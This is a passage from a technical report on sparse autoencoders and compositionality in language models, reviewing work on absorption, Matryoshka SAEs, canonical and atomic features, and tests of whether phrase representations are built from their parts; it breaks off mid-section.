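Here x̂<sub>*m*</sub> is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and *M* is a list of sizes. For Gemma-2-2B the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The full loss also has a term that revives latents that have stopped activating.

Suppose "shovel" is among the first 2,048 latents and "yellow shovel" comes much later. If "shovel" doesn't activate on yellow shovels, the full dictionary can still reconstruct them, but the first 2,048 latents can't. The nested loss includes that error, so "shovel" has to stay active, and the later latent needs to add only what "shovel" leaves out. The nested loss should also discourage merging if the parts come early in the order. If "yellow", "shovel" and "yellow shovel" are all in the last group, it does nothing to separate them.

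With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words did not respond to "Lily" because the name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words still responded to the name.

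The evidence on merging is less direct. Bussmann and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction with the most similar other direction in the dictionary, and found lower similarities in Matryoshka SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) also treats high similarity as a sign of merging. But a network's related features might really point in similar directions, so lower similarity isn't always an improvement.

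Matryoshka SAEs explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK SAEs, and took about 50 percent longer to train. Chanin and colleagues point out that Matryoshka SAEs also bring back hedging, because their first few thousand latents have to work as a narrow dictionary.

Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder direction, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. In a toy dataset with one parent and three children, giving the inner reconstruction a weight of 0.25 produced almost perfect latents. In Gemma-2-2B, making each level's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger level gave better results on several measures than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE. But no single weight can balance every pair of features. On a test of removing spurious correlations, higher weights for the inner levels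 did better, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

### Is the merged latent in the network or only in the dictionary?

A sparse autoencoder may learn a latent for "yellow shovel" because the network has such a feature, or only because the combined latent lowers the training loss. Reconstruction error can't distinguish these cases, because in *Sparse but Wrong* the incorrect dictionary had lower error than the correct one.

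One test uses the interaction term. If the network merely adds "yellow" and "shovel", the merged latent's decoder direction should be a weighted sum of those two directions, and removing them should leave nothing. If the network has a separate feature for the pair, the remainder should resemble the interaction term. Estimating the directions of the parts from inputs with only one part is better than using the dictionary's own latents, which hedging may have distorted. A remainder could still come from a correlated concept, such as "toy".

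Researchers could also create artificial activations by adding up the directions of the parts, with the same frequencies and strengths as in the real data but no interaction. If an SAE trained on these activations learns just as many merged latents, then merged latents in the real dictionary are weak evidence about how the network represents the concepts. The toy experiments suggest that an SAE would learn at least some merged latents from the artificial data.

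Training the SAE on different data can also help explain a merged latent, because it changes how much sparsity the SAE gains by merging without changing the network. If yellow shovels become much rarer in the data and the merged latent still appears, the gain in sparsity is a less likely explanation. If the latent disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because an SAE may also drop a real feature once it becomes rare.

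Matryoshka SAEs can't settle whether a network has features for whole concepts, because their loss favours general latents early in the order whether or not it does. Selecting latents by their influence on the model doesn't solve the problem either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* scores latents by how strongly their activity could affect the model's next-token prediction, and kept a core of 197 latents after seven rounds of training and selection. A merged latent made of two useful parts would also score highly, even if the network never used the parts as a unit.

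Interventions can separate these cases if they remove the parts first. The experiment on "short" did this for a general feature, and the same method would work for conjunctions. One could remove the general "the" and "physics" directions from Bricken and colleagues' latent for "the" in physics texts, then remove the remainder from the model's activations. If this made the model worse at predicting the noun phrases that follow "the" in physics texts, and removing a random direction of the same size did not, the model would be using something beyond the two parts.

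## Do dictionaries converge on a set of basic features?

If an SAE learns a merged latent such as "yellow shovel" only because it lowers the training loss, that latent should appear in some dictionaries but not others, depending on their size, training data and random starting weights. A latent that matches a real feature of the network should appear in most well-trained dictionaries. Researchers disagree about how consistently SAEs learn the same latents.

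In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that dictionaries do not converge on a set of basic features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into simpler ones. They tested for completeness by moving latents between dictionaries, and for atomicity by trying to break latents down into simpler ones.

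### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. To compare two SAEs, they matched each latent in the larger one to the latent in the smaller one with the most similar decoder direction. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They called a latent novel if its best match scored below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

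They then inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. Adding novel latents tended to lower the reconstruction error, but adding reconstruction latents tended to raise it because the stitched dictionary then added the same information twice. The researchers therefore removed the smaller SAE's corresponding latents when they inserted reconstruction latents. By adding novel latents and swapping the rest, they moved step by step from the SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288, and the error fell on average.

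Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs that activate this latent, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the error of the SAE that has the latent was only 0.29 higher. The smallest SAE therefore seems to miss this information altogether. Stitching also worked on two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, though with a threshold of 0.4.

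Some of the larger SAE's reconstruction latents were each close to several latents of the smaller SAE, as a latent for "blue square" would be to latents for "blue" and "square". This suggested that the larger SAE had merged those smaller-SAE latents.

### Taking latents apart

To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. Each training example was one latent's direction instead of an activation. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four to rebuild each direction.

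The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It split one for the Android operating system into latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. When the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to, it chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size, and replacing them with those latents made the meta-SAE only slightly worse.

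The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain roughly 5 percent in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space. Apart from the initial, the parts listed for Einstein would fit other famous German physicists equally well, so whatever is specific to Einstein is presumably in the part of the Einstein direction that the meta-SAE didn't explain.

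The capital E looks like absorption, as when the latent for "short" took over the direction for "starts with S". The network might have separate features for Einstein and for the initial, which the SAE then mixed. The meta-SAE results are good evidence that many latents are composite, but they don't show whether the network has a feature for Einstein.

### Changing only the random seed

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* for SAEs that differ only in the random seed that determines their starting weights.

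Peng and colleagues measured the effect on a text-embedding model from Google. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, allowing only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They could pair 92 percent of latents when the SAEs had 512 latents, 87 percent with 4,096, and 54 percent with 32,768. Leask and colleagues report 94 percent for GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, but their measure lets several latents share one counterpart.

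Small dictionaries are fairly stable across training runs, but large ones are much less so. A latent that appears in only one run may still represent a real feature, because a network may have more rare features than a dictionary has room for, and each run may learn different ones. Still, someone who finds a "yellow shovel" latent in one large SAE should check whether it appears with another seed before drawing conclusions about the network.

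### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that networks do have a unique set of basic features, which they call atoms, and that SAEs recover more of them as they grow, starting with the most common. They begin with the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis and assume that there are *M* atoms, of which at most *K* are active on any input. A rival dictionary *B* has *m* directions, of which at most *k* are active. They also require every dictionary to satisfy

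$$\lVert Bv \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

where γ is a fixed positive number. Here *v* stands for the difference between two lists of latent activities. The condition ensures that different lists never produce the same activation, so that one can recover the list from the activation.

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the inputs cover every combination of *K* atoms, with strengths that vary freely. Under that assumption, the following holds for any dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly:

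- It can't use fewer active directions than the atoms do, so *k* ≥ *K*.
- If it has the same *m* and *k* as the atoms, it consists of the atoms.
- If it has fewer directions than there are atoms, then *k* ≥ 2*K*, so some inputs may need twice as many active directions.

The coloured shapes don't contradict the theorem, even though fifteen merged directions could describe each picture with one active direction instead of two of the eight parts. The theorem doesn't apply to them, because no picture has two colours or two shapes. Real text doesn't cover every combination either. With 1,000 atoms and ten active at a time, there are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> combinations, and many make no sense, such as a text that is entirely in French and entirely in Japanese.

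A second theorem, the recovery principle, applies to dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct. The inputs no longer have to cover every combination of atoms, but each atom must appear without each other atom reasonably often. For each combination that does occur, the strengths of the active atoms must also cover the whole range from 0 to 1, with no set of values too rare or too common. The theorem makes the simplifying assumption that every input has exactly *K* active atoms, and the dictionary has to use the same *K*. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of inputs that contain atom *i*, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common. A dictionary with *m* latents then recovers atom *i* if

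$$p_i \ge C \, T(m)$$

for some constant *C*. This is the reasoning behind the "sidewalktree" example. Someone who often has to describe a tree without a sidewalk does better with separate words, and will keep those words if the vocabulary grows.

The guarantee is weak. If the *i*-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², the number of atoms a dictionary is sure to recover grows only with the square root of its size. For a dictionary with 131,072 latents, that number is about 360 times an unknown constant. SAEs recovered far more atoms than guaranteed in the researchers' simulations.

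For composite concepts, the condition on *B* causes a more serious problem. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "yellow", for "shovel" and for the direction halfway between them. With coefficients of 1, 1 and −√2, the three latents sum to zero, which violates the condition whenever *k* is at least 2. The theorems' comparisons therefore exclude any dictionary that has both parts and their sum. An SAE can still learn such a dictionary, and the sparsity penalty can favor it.

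A third theorem covers families in which a parent atom is active whenever one of its two children is. A large enough dictionary then has a latent that activates on the same inputs as the parent, and one for each child. The directions are no longer unique, because part of the parent's direction can move from one latent to another, as it does in absorption. Peng and colleagues exclude absorption by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. Absorption would then sometimes require the parent's latent to have negative activity, which an SAE can't produce. It is unclear whether "starts with S" and "short" meet this assumption in a language model. The theorem also assumes that each child has one parent, but "yellow shovel" has two.

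### Molecules

Peng and colleagues call a learned direction that mixes several atoms a molecule. Their example is a family with the atoms "pet", "dog" and "cat". What an SAE learns depends on how many latents it can spare for the family:

| Latents for the family | Directions learned | General "pet" latent? |
|---|---|---|
| One | mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" | Yes |
| Two | "pet + dog" and "pet + cat" | No |
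| Three | "pet", "dog" and "cat" | Yes |

The general latent should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows, then return as it grows further. A tight limit on the number of active latents should have a similar effect, because a "pet + dog" latent uses only one of them.

The researchers found this pattern for words that start with "a" in Google's embedding model. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active on at least 88 percent of the words starting with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the best general latent was still active on the "ah" words but on only 24 to 39 percent of the words in the other three groups, which had latents of their own. With 131,072 latents, a general latent was again active on at least 93 percent of the words in every group.

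Peng and colleagues express the latents of the smaller SAEs as sums of latents from the largest one. For instance, one latent in the SAE with 2,048 latents is roughly 0.85 times "ab" plus 0.36 times "a". This assumes that the largest SAE's latents are atoms, so it can't show that they are. Better evidence is that related directions overlap less in the largest SAE. Among latents for words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, although the larger SAE could also use twice as many latents at once.

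### Tests on two embedding models

If the theory is right, many latents should persist as dictionaries grow, dictionaries trained on different data should share latents, and large dictionaries should contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, allowing 32 active latents in the smallest and 128 in the largest.

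They counted a latent as persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE. The percentages below are for the original SAEs and for replacements that could use 128 latents at once:

| Latents | Gemini, original | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, original | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59 | 43 | 51 | 41 |
| 4,096 | 73 | 59 | 69 | 64 |
| 32,768 | 48 | 39 | 39 | 42 |

The headline figure of about 70 percent comes from the middle row. Latents in the 32,768-latent SAEs had to match in only two larger SAEs, but fewer than half did. That share is not far below the 54 percent that matched when only the seed changed, so much of the failure to match may come from random variation in training rather than SAE size. In the larger SAEs, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

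To test the effect of the data, the researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of texts. Any two SAEs shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions. Principal components matched in at most 15 percent of cases and typically in about 1 percent, but they are a weak baseline because they depend heavily on the data and must be at right angles to each other. The overlap between SAEs is still impressive, although some pairs had training texts in common because one collection contained the other four.

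To test the third prediction, the researchers used labels for word prefixes, for continents and countries, and for biological groups from kingdom to genus. For each label, they picked the single latent and threshold that worked best on half of the data and scored that pair on the other half. At every level of every hierarchy, average scores were highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, which fits the prediction.

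The evidence that lost parents return because dictionaries get larger is less convincing. When the smaller SAEs could use 128 latents at once, like the largest, the dip in the score for "starts with A" disappeared. The general latent therefore seems to have returned because the larger SAEs could use more latents at once. *Sparse but Wrong* similarly argues that setting L0 too low damages latents, and Peng and colleagues themselves suggest that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting.

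We should also be careful about extending the results to models that generate text. The embedding is the model's final output, so there are no later layers in which to test whether the atoms affect the model's computation. Peng and colleagues propose testing the internal activations of language models next. They also compared the largest SAEs of the two embedding models and found about 11,000 latents with closely correlated activity, or 8 percent of each dictionary. If all models share the same atoms, most of them are still missing from these SAEs.

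### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Both groups used a threshold of 0.7 for most comparisons, but Leask and colleagues searched the smaller SAE for counterparts to the larger SAE's latents, while Peng and colleagues did the reverse. Both can be right, because 73 percent of 4,096 latents is about 3,000, which is only 2 percent of the largest dictionary. They also agree that small dictionaries are incomplete, since the recovery principle implies this.

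The disagreement is about whether larger dictionaries have more composite latents or fewer. Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 SAEs averaged 35 to 44 active latents, whatever their size. If that is too few, the atomic theory predicts the kind of composite latents that the meta-SAE found. The "Einstein" result therefore counts against the claim that any large SAE finds atoms, but not against the claim that SAEs with enough active latents do. One could test the second claim by training two SAEs of the same size on the same model, one with 40 active latents and one with 200, and running a meta-SAE on each. If the theory is right, the directions of the SAE with 200 active latents should be much harder to decompose.

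The threshold can also match a composite concept with one of its parts. A direction halfway between "blue" and "square" has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with each of them. At a threshold of 0.7, the "blue" latent of a small SAE would count as persistent even if the larger SAE had only "blue square". Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that discards every pair in which either latent has a second possible match. Between 25 and 57 percent of directions still matched across the different training data, so latents that resemble several others can't explain most of the agreement. But the rule would still count a "blue square" latent as matched if the other dictionary had a latent for only one of the parts.

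### Features with more than one dimension

So far, this report has treated a basic feature as a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some basic features need a plane or a higher-dimensional space. To support this claim, they need a way to distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features plotted together.

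Their definition allows any rotation and shift of the space. A feature is reducible if, after such a change, its coordinates split into two groups *a* and *b* that meet one of two conditions:

- The groups are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of parts that are never active together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. Separate directions for breeds of dog would be an example.

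The feature is irreducible if neither condition can hold. Real data rarely meets the conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close it comes with two indices. The first is the least information the two coordinates share under any rotation, which is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line.

In GPT-2, the days of the week form a circle in the correct order. The two coordinates of a point on the circle are related, since a point at the far left must be at middle height. They shared 0.95 bits of information even under the rotation that minimized this amount. A narrow band could contain at most 48 percent of the points. By both measures, the circle was closer to irreducible than typical groups of latents.

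The researchers found the circle by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and examining each group's combined reconstruction. Two latents could span the plane, but both would then have to be active for most days. The sparsity penalty instead favours many latents spread around the circle, perhaps one for each day. Someone who read these latents one at a time would find clean detectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" and could easily miss the circle.

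Models also use the circle to calculate with days. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 correctly and Llama completed 29. The researchers then moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. Mistral also placed times described as "very early on" a given day closer to the previous day, as one would expect if the circle represents continuous time.

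By this standard, "Tuesday" is a position in a two-dimensional feature. It is not a basic feature itself, nor is it a sum of meaningful parts, because the two coordinates have no obvious meaning of their own. This is a problem for any method that looks for one direction per concept, even if a linear probe for "Tuesday" works perfectly.

It also conflicts with the atomic theory, which treats every basic feature as a line. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce curved shapes if their activity is correlated, and they show small sets of latents that trace out dates and colours. The evidence doesn't settle which description is better. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable examples apart from days, months and years, and they concede that their definition is statistical and doesn't address how the model uses a feature.

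### Parents and children in space

Related concepts might also have overlapping directions in the network itself. Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose that, after a suitable rescaling of the space, a narrower concept's vector is the broader concept's vector plus a component perpendicular to it. For "mammal" and "animal", that component represents what distinguishes mammals from other animals.

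If that extra component has the same length as the vector for "animal", the cosine similarity between "mammal" and "animal" is 0.707. If "bird" has an equally long component at right angles to the one for "mammal", "bird" and "mammal" have a similarity of 0.5. Overlap between related latents could therefore reflect the network's geometry instead of a fault in the dictionary.

This is compatible with the atomic theory, which uses a different vector for the same concept. Park and colleagues' vector for "mammal" includes everything that follows from being a mammal, while the atom would be only the component that "mammal" adds to "animal". A latent that points along "animal" plus this component is a molecule in the atomic theory and the complete concept in Park and colleagues' description. For a conjunction with two parents, such as "yellow shovel", subtracting both parents leaves the interaction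 term. This term may be zero, in which case "yellow shovel" would have a vector but no atom.

### Matching latents to human labels

Even if dictionaries converged, someone would still have to connect their latents to concepts that people use. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compares two ways of doing this for image models. It uses photographs of birds with labels such as "striped belly" and photographs of everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. One of the methods, one-to-one matching, chooses the latent with the highest F1 score for each label. This fails if the SAE has spread the concept over several latents.

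The alternative, many-to-one matching, builds a small group of latents for each label:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the label.
2. Remove the labelled pictures on which it is active.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the pictures that remain.
4. Stop when another latent no longer improves the group's F1 score, or when the group reaches its maximum size, three in the main experiments.

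Groups of latents did better than single latents for all four types of SAE tested. They still scored well below linear probes trained on the same image embeddings, so the probes recovered information that the SAEs had not isolated in a few latents.

The paper motivates the method by suggesting that "striped belly" may be split between a latent for stripes and one for bellies. But the algorithm counts a group of latents as active if any one of them is active. This works for a concept that an SAE has split into cases, such as striped bellies on sparrows and on thrushes, but not for a conjunction, which requires all parts to be present.

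Suppose there are equal numbers of yellow shovels, yellow buckets, red shovels and red buckets, and the SAE has perfect latents for each colour and each object. The "yellow" latent alone has an F1 score of 0.67 for "yellow shovel". It is active on every yellow shovel, so the algorithm has no labelled pictures left to cover and stops. Adding "shovel" would lower the score to 0.5, because the group would also be active on red shovels. Requiring both latents to be active would give a perfect score. An evaluation for composite concepts should therefore allow "and" as well as "or", and penalize complicated combinations to limit accidental matches.

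Large dictionaries can match labels by accident. The researchers found that even among untrained SAEs, larger ones matched the labels better because there were more latents to choose from. They corrected the matching scores for this. The same effect could inflate Peng and colleagues' hierarchy scores, which are also based on the best latent from dictionaries of very different sizes.

The researchers therefore added a test in which an image generator changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed one object from a scene. A latent matched to an attribute should switch on when the attribute is added and off when it is removed. For TopK SAEs, the matches on bird photographs improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the scores on the edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. In the larger dictionaries, many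 of the better-matched latents apparently responded to something that accompanies the attribute rather than to the attribute itself.

The decline seems to count against Peng and colleagues' advice to train larger SAEs, but it might again come from allowing too few active latents, since most of the SAEs in this comparison used 32 at every size. The image dictionaries were also small, with at most 4,096 latents.

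## Is the representation of a phrase or a fact built from its parts?

The meta-SAE in the previous section split the latent for Albert Einstein into simpler directions, but that doesn't show whether GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from them. A more direct test is to predict the activation for a whole phrase, such as "yellow shovel", from one vector for each part. If the prediction also works for phrases that weren't used to fit it, the network's representation of such phrases follows a rule.

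### Predicting the whole from its parts

Jacob Andreas turned this idea into a measure in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019). He starts with a set of inputs, the network's representation *r*(*s*) of each input *s*, and a tree that shows how each input breaks down. The tree for "yellow shovel" is just the pair (yellow, shovel), and longer phrases have trees inside trees. The researcher chooses a distance δ and a composition function, written ∗, that turns two vectors into one. Each part *p* gets a vector η<sub>*p*</sub>, and the prediction for a tree is built from the bottom up:

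$$\hat{r}(p) = \eta_p \qquad \hat{r}(\langle t, u \rangle) = \hat{r}(t) * \hat{r}(u)$$

An optimiser then sets the part vectors so that the predictions are as close as possible to the real representations. The distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error:

$$\mathrm{TRE}(s) = \delta\big(r(s),\ \hat{r}(\text{tree of } s)\big) \quad \text{with } \eta \text{ chosen to minimise } \sum_s \delta\big(r(s),\ \hat{r}(\text{tree of } s)\big)$$

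If the composition function is addition, this error measures the interaction term. Suppose the phrases are the four combinations of "yellow" or "red" with "shovel" or "bucket", and δ is the squared distance. The best additive fit differs from each of the four representations by a vector a quarter as long as the interaction term, so the error is zero only if each phrase's representation is the sum of one vector for each of its words.

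Addition gives an adjective the same effect on every noun. In 2010, Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli proposed a more flexible method, in which each noun is a vector and each adjective is a matrix that multiplies it. A matrix can represent "fake", for example. If four coordinates stand for "gun", "passport", "fires" and "officially valid", a real gun is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a real passport is (0, 1, 0, 1). A matrix that keeps the first two coordinates and sets the others to zero turns both into fakes. No single added vector can do this, because the gun requires adding (0, 0, −1, 0) and the passport requires adding (0, 0, 0, −1).

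Baroni and Zamparelli estimated the matrices by regression, using vectors that recorded which words occur near a noun or phrase in a large collection of text. The matrices predicted the vectors of new phrases better than addition did, but they have many more weights to fit: 90,000 per adjective if each vector has 300 numbers. If the data contains fewer than 300 nouns for an adjective, and none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix will reproduce the phrases' vectors exactly, whatever those vectors are.

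Andreas points out that if every input has its own tree and the composition function is unrestricted, the function can be a lookup table that lists the right answer for each pair of parts, so the error is zero for any network. A low error is therefore informative only if the function is simple or also predicts phrases it wasn't fitted to. A high error may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong function.

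### Pieces of words

Language models have to combine parts even within single words, because they often receive a word as several tokens. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) collected 3,432 English words that six models can process either as one token or as two. For example, "limit" can be split into "li" and "mit". They ran the word and each piece through the model separately, then combined the two pieces' activations element by element, by adding them, multiplying them or taking their absolute difference.

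To compare the results with the whole-word activations, they fitted a rotation *W*:

$$W = \arg\min_{W \text{ a rotation}} \lVert XW - Y \rVert$$

Each row of *X* is a combined vector, and the same row of *Y* is the activation for the whole word. The researchers fitted *W* on 2,745 words. On the other 687, they counted how often the rotated vector was nearest to the correct whole word. Allowing only rotations was important because activations in these models have more than 3,500 numbers, so an unrestricted matrix could have matched all the training words perfectly even if the pieces were unrelated to them.

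Addition consistently did better than the other two operations, but how well depended on the model. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the sum of the pieces matched the whole word well throughout the network. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, the match was good in early layers but broke down in later ones. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it was moderate at the input and almost absent after that. Versions of the models without instruction tuning showed the same three patterns.

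The sum also worked in Llama's middle layers when the researchers fed both pieces in together. This is weaker evidence for addition than it seems, because the second piece's activation can then include information from the first and may already represent the whole word.

It is also unclear how much of this is composition of meaning. "Li" and "mit" are not parts of the meaning of "limit". About two thirds of the words in the dataset have no smaller meaningful parts, so the sum may identify them by their spelling. Words that do have meaningful parts, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", matched better in every model, so meaning probably contributes too.

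A linear probe trained on the summed vectors distinguished the words with meaningful parts from the others. Its F1 score was above 0.8, even in the Llama models, compared with about 0.56 for guessing. A probe can therefore detect a property of a word from the sum of its parts' vectors, even where that sum does not reproduce the word's own vector.

### Good probes and poor answers

Dhar and colleagues' probes worked on adjective-noun phrases even though the models' own answers were erratic. The twelve models they tested were a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a larger version from each of four families. One test, AddOne, asks whether a sentence with an added adjective still implies the original sentence. On this test, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an F1 score of 78, but its instruction-tuned version scored only 18. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 78 with 7 billion parameters and 13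 with 14 billion.

These scores may reflect a tendency to repeat one answer more than an ability to combine meanings. On PLANE, the test with questions such as whether a small elephant is a small animal, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. A model gets this score if it gives the same answer to every question and each of the two possible answers is correct equally often. On AddOne, three models from different families all scored exactly 78.49, which also looks like the result of a fixed answer. If so, the fall from 78 to 18 may be a switch from nearly always answering "yes" to mostly answering "no".

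The probes don't show much about composition either. "Alleged" tends to cancel the noun and "red" doesn't, so a probe could do well by recognising the adjective and ignoring the noun. The probes were trained on activations from every fifth layer and typically worked best in the middle of the network. Dhar and colleagues did not fit a composition function to the phrases, and they point out that they did not test whether the models use the information the probes detect.

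### Merging the tokens of a word

If a model has combined the tokens of a word or phrase into a unit by some layer, replacing them with one vector at that layer should do little harm. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested this in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* by merging the activations of all tokens in a word and then running the rest of the model. The merged vector was the mean, sum or maximum of the activations, or just the last token's activation. The models had to name a word from its definition, or give a synonym or a more general term for a word. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly before the intervention.

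For the definitions, mean merging lowered accuracy by the following percentages, depending on how deep in the network it took place:

| Model | At 1% of depth | At 25% | At 75% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |

The researchers conclude that composition is spread over many layers, because representations don't switch from tokens to larger units at any single layer. They suggest that training favors this because it scores only the final prediction, so the model can keep tokens separate in earlier layers and combine them in later ones.

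The small losses near the end are weak evidence that the model has assembled the words by then. A model predicts the next word from its last position, so once the relevant information has moved there, merging earlier positions can't do much damage, whether or not that information is in the form of whole words.

As a control, the researchers merged random groups of tokens a quarter of the way through the network. A fine-tuned GPT-2 large kept 37 percent of its accuracy, compared with 92 percent when they grouped tokens by word. For Llama 3 3B the figures were 39 and 69 percent. Word boundaries therefore matter to these models, although random groups may also lower accuracy by joining tokens that are far apart. Rescaling the merged vectors to their original length made little difference in most cases. But when the researchers copied the merged vector back into every position of the word, Llama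 3 3B kept only 3 percent of its accuracy, apparently because later layers rely on differences between the tokens of a word.

Keeping only the last token of each word harmed some models far more than others. At a quarter of the depth, Llama 3 8B lost 95 percent and Gemma 2B lost 89 percent, while GPT-2 large and Qwen 3B lost less than 20 percent. Word meaning alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The claim that larger models are more fragile has exceptions, since Llama 3 3B was more fragile than Llama 3 8B.

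The researchers also merged whole phrases, which they identified with a grammar parser. This did more damage on synonyms and general terms. It may mean that the models don't form phrases as units, or that their units differ from the parser's. Either possibility makes it risky for someone probing for "yellow shovel" to assume that the concept is represented at one token in one layer.

### What happens to "shovel" when the shovel is yellow

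Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, ran the most direct test of whether SAE latents combine like parts. They reason that a yellow shovel is still fully a shovel, so the latents active for "yellow shovel" should include those active for "shovel", plus some for "yellow".

They built 200 sequences by putting one to five adjectives, mostly for properties like colour, size and condition, in front of a noun. Each phrase went into the sentence "This is a …", and the researchers recorded which latents were active at the noun. The adjectives come first because a language model's activation at the noun can only depend on earlier words. If *F*<sub>0</sub> is the set of latents active for the noun alone and *F*<sub>*k*</sub> the set with *k* adjectives, the share of lost latents is

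$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}$$

where the numerator counts latents in *F*<sub>0</sub> that are missing from *F*<sub>*k*</sub>. In Gemma 3 270M, the model on which they focus, this share was typically between 20 and 60 percent. Other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed similar losses. More adjectives led to more losses, but the first one usually had the largest effect. Deeper layers lost more than early ones, and with a single adjective the share levelled off at around half.

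A TopK SAE can't pass this test even if the model represents the shovel in exactly the same way. Suppose the SAE always has 32 active latents and the noun is one token. If "yellow" switches on four new latents at the noun, four of the original 32, or 12.5 percent, have to switch off. Most of the SAEs in the study let the number of active latents vary, so the limit doesn't apply to them directly. But training still keeps the average number low, which creates some pressure to drop old latents when new ones switch on.

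Bolik and colleagues then checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the network. They took the SAE from the layer where a latent was lost and ran it on the activations of all previous layers. With one adjective, about 60 percent of the latents lost in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M had been active in an earlier layer, usually at the noun itself. The share was lower for latents lost in early and late layers. It was about 40 percent across all layers in Llama 3.1 8B and about 80 percent in Mistral 7B.

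The researchers infer from this that the model still uses many of the lost latents. That goes beyond the evidence, because a property can be readable in one layer without affecting later computation. The method also relies on a latent having the same meaning in layers on which its SAE was not trained.

They also checked how far the encoder's scores for the lost latents fell below the threshold for activity. In the Gemma SAEs, about 80 percent of the lost latents that had been active earlier had scores near zero at the noun, and few had clearly negative scores, so the adjective had mostly removed the activity rather than pushed the activation in the opposite direction. In Mistral, almost all the scores were negative. Counting latents as either active or lost makes the change look more abrupt than it is, since a small drop across the threshold counts as much as a strong latent disappearing.

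The study weighs several explanations:

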